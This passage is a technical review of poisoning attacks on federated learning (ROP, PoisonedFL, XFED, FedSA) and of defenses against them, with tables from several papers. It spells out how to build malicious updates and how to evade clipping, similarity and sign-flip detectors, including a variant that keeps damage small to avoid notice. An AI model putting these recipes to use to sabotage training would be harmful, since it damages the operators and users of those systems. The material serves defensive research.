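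*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests a "shift-back" attack, in which malicious clients wait for a round in which they are the majority, then all send the difference between the initial model and the current one. This pushes the model back towards its starting point. With worker momentum as the base method, no robust rule in the test withstood the attack unless the server also clipped updates.

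Sampling a larger share of clients makes such majorities rarer. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) combines robust rules with a different form of momentum and samples half of the clients in each step. On MNIST, the coordinate-wise median collapsed under two attacks, while Krum and the geometric median did not under any.

Momentum also depends on clients taking part repeatedly. If the server samples 10% of clients per round, a client's last ten gradients span about 100 rounds, and it computed the older ones on a model that has since changed. In a system as large as Gboard, many phones might take part only once. Momentum gives no protection on a client's first message, (1 − β)g_i, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

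*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) addresses both problems by having the server store every client's most recent momentum. In each round, the server applies the robust rule to the new vectors from sampled clients and to slightly reduced copies of the stored vectors from all other clients. Even if all ten sampled clients are malicious, the malicious share of the rule's inputs is still the same as in the whole population. With 20% of clients malicious and 10% sampled per round, this method had the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, in tests where existing methods failed.

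Keeping this memory requires storing one model-sized vector per client, which is manageable for a group of hospitals but difficult for a million phones. The stored vectors also become less accurate the longer a client goes without participating.

Participation may not be random either. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that defenses using history typically assume clients are sampled independently from one round to the next. If honest phones are available only at certain hours, an attacker whose devices stay online all day could be overrepresented for many rounds in a row.

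Non-IID data weaken the defense with or without sampling. Momentum cancels noise that changes from round to round, but an honest client with unusual data differs from the others in the same way every round, much like an attacker who applies a constant shift. In experiments by Özfatura and colleagues, centered clipping at β = 0.99 reached 85% accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack with identically distributed data, but only 61% without it. Sampling makes this worse because the mix of clients changes each round, so the previous aggregate becomes a poorer center for clipping.

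### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

The centre of the clipping region is also easy to predict. The server sends out a new model every round, so a client that knows the learning rate can work out the last aggregate v from two consecutive models. The server clips around that same v in the next round.

Earlier attacks place their updates near the mean of the current honest updates, which may be some distance from v. When the server clips such an update, it shrinks the malicious part along with the honest part. ROP starts from v, which leaves the whole radius τ for the malicious perturbation. Centered clipping limits only the length of the difference from v, so the attacker can choose any direction for the perturbation.

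The attacker wants the perturbation to point in nearly the same direction every round. Özfatura and colleagues measured this for the perturbations in A Little Is Enough. On identically distributed CIFAR-10 data, the cosine similarity between consecutive perturbations averaged 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with momentum at β = 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. When they reversed the perturbation's sign every other round, training under trimmed mean converged normally. This supports the view of Karimireddy and colleagues that A Little Is Enough is a time-coupled attack, at least when data are identically distributed and every client takes part in every round.

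ROP constructs its update as follows:

1. The attacker takes a weighted average of v and the current honest mean, with 90% of the weight on v.
2. It takes a vector with 1 in every position, removes the part that is parallel to this average, and scales the rest to length 1. The result is at right angles to the direction in which training has been moving.
3. It adds this perturbation to v, and every malicious client sends the sum.

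For example, suppose the model has two parameters, and v and the honest mean are both (2, 0). Removing the part of (1, 1) that is parallel to v leaves (0, 1), so the malicious clients send (2, 1). This is exactly 1 away from v, so a server with τ = 1 doesn't clip it. Momentum makes v change slowly, which keeps the perturbation pointing in nearly the same direction in later rounds. The attack also moves v, so the server centres its next clipping region on a poisoned value.

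Comparing the updates' directions with v wouldn't expose the attack. With β = 0.9 and τ = 1, malicious updates had an average cosine similarity to v of 0.44, compared with 0.07 for honest ones.

The main experiments assume an attacker who has the clients' data and can calculate the honest updates, but doesn't know the aggregation rule. Most of this knowledge is unnecessary, because the attacker can use v alone in the first step, without estimating the honest mean. On identically distributed CIFAR-10 data, this version reduced centered clipping to 40% accuracy at β = 0.9 and 57% at β = 0.99, compared with 46% and 49% for the standard version. However, all 25 clients took part in every round. If only some clients were sampled each round, the malicious ones would have to share the models they receive to keep track of v.

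### How much damage ROP does

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with 5 of 25 clients malicious and β = 0.99.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough, IID | ROP, IID | A Little Is Enough, non-IID | ROP, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 85% | 49% | 61% | 26% |
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 65% | 34% | 18% |
| RFA | 72% | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 66% | 56% | 49% |

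According to the abstract, ROP can reduce accuracy "up to %33". This must mean a fall of 33 percentage points, not a final accuracy of 33%, because the body of the paper reports a reduction of nearly 35% for centered clipping on IID data, where final accuracy was 49%, compared with about 85% under weaker attacks. The fall was larger on non-IID data, where centered clipping with τ = 1 kept 83% accuracy when malicious clients merely trained on wrong labels, but only 26% under ROP.

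The row for τ = 1 is a fair test of the defense. Karimireddy and colleagues used a default radius of 100 and recommended multiplying it by 1 − β for this form of momentum, which gives 1 at β = 0.99. A smaller radius limits ROP more on IID data, but it also restricts honest clients. On non-IID data with momentum, centered clipping with τ = 0.1 failed to converge even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues had found the method stable across a wide range of radii, but they ran that test without momentum.

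Trimmed mean did better than centered clipping against ROP on both data splits, although it had the advantage of being given the exact number of malicious clients. The default attack places its updates near v, which is ideal against centered clipping but not against a rule that compares clients only with one another.

Task difficulty also matters. On non-IID MNIST, centered clipping with τ = 1 and β = 0.99 still reached 98% accuracy under ROP. On CIFAR-100, with IID data, it reached 19% under ROP and 59% under A Little Is Enough.

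These results are consistent with the convergence proof for centered clipping, which covers at most 10% malicious clients and gives a very loose bound even then. But ROP also does damage when fewer than 10% of clients are malicious. With 2 of 25 clients malicious and β = 0.9, accuracy on IID data was 80% under ROP and 87% under A Little Is Enough. On non-IID data, which the proof doesn't cover, the figures were 63% and 85%.

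### Hiding the clipping centre

Özfatura and colleagues also propose a defense, sequential centered clipping, which makes the centre harder to predict. The server sorts clients by the cosine similarity between their momentum and v, and divides them into three groups. It then forms buckets by drawing one client at random from each group. It averages the updates in the first bucket, clips that average around v, and uses the result as the centre for clipping the next bucket's average. It continues until it has used every client.

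Malicious clients that send identical updates have the same similarity to v, so they tend to end up in the same group. Most buckets then contain at most one of them, along with two honest clients whose updates dilute the malicious one. The attacker also can't tell in advance which centre the server will use for a given client.

On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9, this defense kept accuracy close to its level without an attack, for both IID and non-IID data. Özfatura and colleagues claim "complete robustness against ROP", but they tested the defense against existing attacks and the original ROP, not against a version of ROP redesigned to defeat it. An attacker who knows about the sorting could give its clients updates with different similarities to v, so that several malicious updates end up in the same bucket. Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that this can already happen under A Little Is Enough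 when honest updates vary a lot, and recommend combining the defense with worker momentum to reduce that variation.

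## One direction held throughout training: PoisonedFL, and XFED's challenge to it

ROP keeps its perturbation aligned by following the server's previous aggregate. PoisonedFL is simpler. The attacker picks a random direction at the start and pushes the model that way in every round. The attacker's clients are fake, have no training data, and see only the global models that the server sends them.

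### Why earlier attacks cancelled themselves out

Xie and colleagues measured how often earlier attacks change direction between rounds. In each round, they counted the parameters for which a malicious update had the opposite sign from the round before, because raising a parameter in one round and lowering it in the next makes the changes offset each other. They used MNIST and trimmed mean, with one fake client for every five genuine ones.

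Under the Fang attack, about 10% of signs flipped per round during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The rate later rose above 40%, close to the 50% that random signs would give, and the model recovered. Under MPAF, the fake-client attack by Cao and Gong, the rate was always above 35%.

MPAF aims at a fixed point, the bad model w′ chosen at the start, rather than in a fixed direction. The sign of a parameter's malicious update flips only when that parameter in the global model crosses its value in w′. A flip rate of 35% therefore means many parameters were jumping back and forth across their targets.

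These results are compatible with the finding by Özfatura and colleagues that A Little Is Enough keeps nearly the same direction across rounds. Their study tested a different attack and looked only at the perturbation, whereas the flipping rate covers the whole update, including any part copied from honest clients.

### How PoisonedFL builds an update

Before the first round, the attacker draws a sign vector s, which assigns +1 or −1 to each parameter with equal probability. The signs never change. In each round, the attacker chooses only the magnitudes, and every fake client sends the same update:

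1. The attacker takes the last change in the global model, rescales the previous malicious update to the same length, and subtracts it. The absolute values of the result, scaled to a total length of 1, estimate how much honest clients are changing each parameter relative to the others.
2. It multiplies these magnitudes by c times the length of the last global change, where c starts at 8.
3. It gives each magnitude its sign from s.

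For example, suppose the model has two parameters, s is (+1, −1), and the last global change was (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The previous malicious update, rescaled to length 1, was (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting it from the global change gives (−0.2, 1.4). Taking absolute values and rescaling to length 1 gives relative magnitudes of about 0.14 and 0.99. With c = 8, every fake client sends roughly (1.1, −7.9). An update eight times as long as the last global change may not stand out, because averaging cancels much of the noise in individual updates, leaving the global change shorter than the updates themselves.

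The attacker can test whether the server is filtering out the malicious updates by comparing s with the signs of the model's total change over the last 50 rounds. If no malicious update had any effect, each sign matches with probability one half, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. For a model with one million parameters, the mean is 500,000 and the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.25) = 500. A significance level of p = 0.01 puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at about 501,163 matches. If fewer signs match, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, but never lets it fall below 0.5.

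The threshold is only 50.12% of the parameters, so passing the test shows that some malicious updates are getting through, but not that the model is failing. When the attack ran on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, 95% to 100% of the signs matched under the six aggregation rules that Xie and colleagues checked.

### What PoisonedFL did to eight defenses

The experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server sampled 10% of clients per round. Training ran for 6,000 rounds on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The other datasets were Purchase, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST. Xie and colleagues tested eight defenses, including FLCert, which trains separate models on ten groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote. The table gives error rates with and without PoisonedFL. Random guessing gives an error of 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99% on Purchase.

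| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.13% → 75.28% | 34.75% → 90.00% | 11.09% → 73.59% |
| Median | 4.72% → 86.49% | 34.47% → 90.01% | 16.73% → 70.50% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.14% → 88.73% | 34.68% → 90.00% | 8.35% → 53.86% |
| Norm clipping | 2.33% → 90.26% | 34.99% → 90.02% | 8.26% → 70.72% |
| FLTrust | 3.43% → 88.65% | 34.83% → 88.81% | 21.45% → 67.27% |
| FLAME | 2.86% → 88.59% | 37.52% → 80.12% | 12.25% → 28.09% |
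| FLCert | 3.34% → 88.06% | 37.92% → 90.00% | 18.32% → 43.56% |
| FLDetector | 4.72% → 90.02% | 34.47% → 90.00% | 16.73% → 99.38% |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. Xie and colleagues published a later version at CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, and the supplement to that version reports the same MNIST results for the median, trimmed mean, FLTrust and FLCert.

The seven older attacks did much less damage, although Xie and colleagues gave five of them access to every honest update. None of the seven raised the error above 7% on MNIST under Multi-Krum. MPAF raised it to 31% under norm clipping but had almost no effect on Multi-Krum, FLTrust or FLAME. It multiplies its updates by a million, which makes them easy to discard.

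PoisonedFL did the least damage on Purchase under FLAME. FLAME let through 44% of the malicious updates there and Multi-Krum 32%, but the model's total change had a length of 66 under FLAME and 254 under Multi-Krum. Under most older attacks, the length was about 25. FLAME also clips the updates it keeps, which may explain why the model changed less than under Multi-Krum.

On the Purchase dataset, FLTrust, which scores each update against the server's own update, gave malicious updates an average share of 0.008 of the total weight, slightly more than the 0.007 it gave honest ones. The malicious share varied much more from round to round than the honest share, but an attack that always pushes in the same direction doesn't have to succeed in every round.

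Even with only 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones, the attack broke every defense tested on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Worker momentum with centered clipping was not tested.

### Detectors that compare rounds

FLDetector, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues proposed in 2022, does use information from earlier rounds. An honest client computes all its updates from the same data, so they should be consistent from round to round. Clients that make up their updates should be less consistent. In the experiments, the server monitored all clients for 300 rounds, removed the ones that FLDetector flagged, and retrained the model with median aggregation.

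With FLDetector, the error after retraining on MNIST was the same under the Fang and MPAF attacks as without an attack. But PoisonedFL's updates are consistent by design, and FLDetector classed all of its fake clients as honest on all five datasets.

FLDetector had already failed against some older attacks. On MNIST, Min-Sum raised the error to 99.65% with FLDetector but only to 6.28% with the median alone. The detector probably removed so many honest clients that the malicious ones became the majority.

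Xie and colleagues then built a detector for the opposite problem, clients that are too consistent. It counts how many signs flip between consecutive rounds for each client, divides the clients into two clusters, and removes the cluster with fewer flips, unless the clusters are too close together to separate. Ordinary PoisonedFL clients never flip a sign, so this detector finds them easily.

The attacker can respond by having each fake client flip a random fraction of its signs in every round and shrink those parameters' values to 0.000001. On CIFAR-10, once clients flipped about 8% of their signs, the detector found none of them, and the model still ended up guessing at random. The flips do little to weaken the attack because the parameters involved barely change. A server that ignored very small values when counting flips might still catch this version, but Xie and colleagues didn't test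 that.

They also tried a detector that looks for clients sending nearly identical updates. The attacker evaded it by adding separate random noise to each fake client's magnitudes. This noise had to be large, about 1.2 times the length of the original update, but much of it cancels when the server combines the updates. A third defense rescaled the model's total change to a fixed length. This reduced the error, but the error stayed high because rescaling doesn't correct the direction.

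### XFED: malicious clients that never communicate

In XFED, the malware attack that Mouri and colleagues proposed in April 2026, each infected device works alone. It trains normally on its own data, then shifts the result by a distance μ in a harmful direction.

μ is meant to be about the largest shift that won't look like an outlier. The device calculates it from the global model's changes over the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which measures how far changes typically are from that median. The length of the resulting vector is μ. For example, with one parameter and past changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median is 1.0 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, so μ is 1.4.

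In the stronger of XFED's two versions, the direction is the opposite of the client's own honest training result. The paper calls this result an update, but its formulas define it as the whole local model. If the formulas are taken literally, XFED pulls all the weights towards zero. This would explain how the clients can act together without communicating, since they all start each round from the same global model.

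Suppose the global model is (3, 4), and two infected devices train to (3.1, 3.9) and (2.9, 4.1). Their honest changes are exactly opposite. But with μ = 1, they send about (2.48, 3.12) and (2.32, 3.28), both of which pull the model towards zero.

The main MNIST experiment used 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, from about 95% without an attack. SignGuard clusters updates by their proportions of positive, negative and zero values.

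| Defense | XFED | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.43 | 83.62 |
| Median | 12.21 | 8.28 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.19 | 14.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.50 | 4.69 |
| SignGuard | 81.18 | 6.87 |
| FoolsGold | 36.11 | 3.38 |
| FLAME | 79.24 | 3.56 |
| FLTrust | 7.35 | 7.20 |

XFED did the most damage to defenses that accept or reject whole updates. These defenses apply an accepted update in full, while the median and trimmed mean limit each parameter separately. However, Multi-Krum also selects whole updates, and it resisted XFED about as well as the median did.

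Mouri and colleagues emphasize FLTrust as the exception. In their main tests on six datasets, XFED never lowered its accuracy by more than 8.83 points. This protection depends on the server's clean data being representative. On the Purchase dataset, when 90% of that data came from a single class, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and XFED lowered it by another 17.1 points.

### Why the two papers disagree about PoisonedFL

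PoisonedFL cost Multi-Krum 73 points of MNIST accuracy in one paper and 4.69 in the other. For FLAME, the figures are 86 and 3.56. The experiments differed in many ways:

| MNIST experiment | Xie and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 1,200 genuine and 240 fake | 100, with 20% malicious |
| Taking part in each round | 10% | All |
| Rounds | 6,000 | 275 |
| Training images per client | 50 | 600 |
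| Data split | Non-IID | IID |
| Network | Convolutional | Fully connected |
| Measure | Final error rate | Fall in accuracy, averaged over the last 10% of rounds |

The choice of measure can hardly explain gaps of about 68 and 82 points. The data split probably doesn't explain them either, because Xie and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 from IID to highly non-IID, and PoisonedFL reduced the model to random guessing at every setting.

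The Purchase dataset allows a closer comparison, because both papers split it evenly among clients and trained fully connected networks with the same learning rate and batch size. Mouri and colleagues also ran the Purchase experiment twice, once with all 100 clients taking part and once with the server sampling 1% of 10,000 clients per round. The table shows the accuracy lost to PoisonedFL, in percentage points.

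| Defense | Xie and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues, 100 clients | Mouri and colleagues, 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 53.8 | 35.7 | 43.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.5 | 43.0 | 62.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 62.5 | 4.7 | 41.4 |
| FLTrust | 45.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| FLAME | 15.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The two papers roughly agree about the median and trimmed mean. For Multi-Krum, most of the gap between them disappears when the server samples clients. Mouri and colleagues ran both of their tests for 500 rounds with about 100 updates per round, so the number of rounds can't explain why the two runs differ.

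Sampling could explain it. When all 100 clients take part, the number of malicious updates is the same in every round, and a server that discards that many can in principle remove them all. With random sampling, a round expected to contain 20 malicious updates will contain more than 20 about 44% of the time. If the server always discards exactly 20, the extra ones get through however suspicious they look. Xie and colleagues found that the sampling rate made almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST, but they ran out of GPU memory for the case that matters here, Multi-Krum with all clients taking part.

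The amount of data per client may also contribute. Dividing Purchase among 10,000 clients leaves each with about 16 examples, compared with almost 1,600 each when there are 100 clients. Honest updates based on 16 examples are noisier, which makes malicious ones harder to detect.

Neither factor explains the gap under FLTrust, which is over 40 points with or without sampling. The number of rounds might explain it, because PoisonedFL relies on small pushes adding up under FLTrust, and Xie and colleagues trained for thousands of rounds. A short run also gives the attacker little time to adjust, because the first test covers 50 rounds, almost a fifth of the 275-round MNIST run.

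PoisonedFL's settings are another possible cause. Mouri and colleagues say the attack is very sensitive to them but don't list the ones they used. When Xie and colleagues deliberately made the malicious updates far too large, the attack still worked against the median, trimmed mean and norm clipping, but was much weaker against Multi-Krum. Mouri and colleagues found a similar pattern on Purchase with 100 clients, which could mean that their updates stayed too large for too long.

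Neither paper varied the number of rounds or compared PoisonedFL's settings in the other paper's setup. Both groups have released their code, so running PoisonedFL with 100 clients for 6,000 rounds would be a practical first test. Until someone does, each paper's results for the other attacks deserve some caution. For example, Xie and colleagues found that A Little Is Enough had no measurable effect on Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, while Zhao and colleagues measured an error of 83% for the same combination.

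### Does PoisonedFL need communication?

Mouri and colleagues call an attack non-collusive if malicious clients share no information with one another or with a command server while creating their updates. In their definition, K_i is everything client i knows when it creates its update, and P_i is what it knew before the round, including its code, its data and earlier global models. The attack is non-collusive if K_i − P_i and K_j − P_j have nothing in common for every pair of malicious clients i and j.

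This definition leaves out anything the attacker loads onto the clients in advance, so PoisonedFL might qualify too, though neither paper draws this conclusion. The attacker could put the starting value of c in the malware, along with the sign vector or just the random seed that generates it. The remaining steps use only global models, so clients that had received the same models would calculate the same update without communicating. MPAF could work the same way with a preloaded w′.

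However, clients that the server samples only occasionally would miss some global models and might calculate different magnitudes, although their signs would still agree. XFED has a similar problem because it also depends on a history of global models. The definition also rules out "implicit" sharing, which could cover a preloaded sign vector. But XFED's clients also share code and settings, and they get a common direction from the current global model. Taken literally, the formula would make even XFED collusive, because all its clients receive that model during the round. Mouri and colleagues presumably exempt the global model because it isn't private.

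If PoisonedFL can run this way, a defender can't count on detecting it by looking for traffic between infected devices.

### Stopping at a chosen level of damage

PoisonedFL and XFED are both designed to do as much damage as possible, which a server operator will eventually notice. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan et al., 2025) proposes FedSA, an attack that instead aims for a preset amount of damage, such as a 10% reduction in accuracy. It uses sliding mode control, an engineering method that keeps correcting a system until it reaches a target state and then holds it there despite disturbances. In FedSA, the system is the global model and the corrections are the malicious updates.

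Pan and colleagues report that FedSA reaches the chosen accuracy precisely and with fewer malicious clients. The attacker also controls how quickly accuracy falls. An operator could mistake a small, stable drop in accuracy for the limit of what the model can learn.
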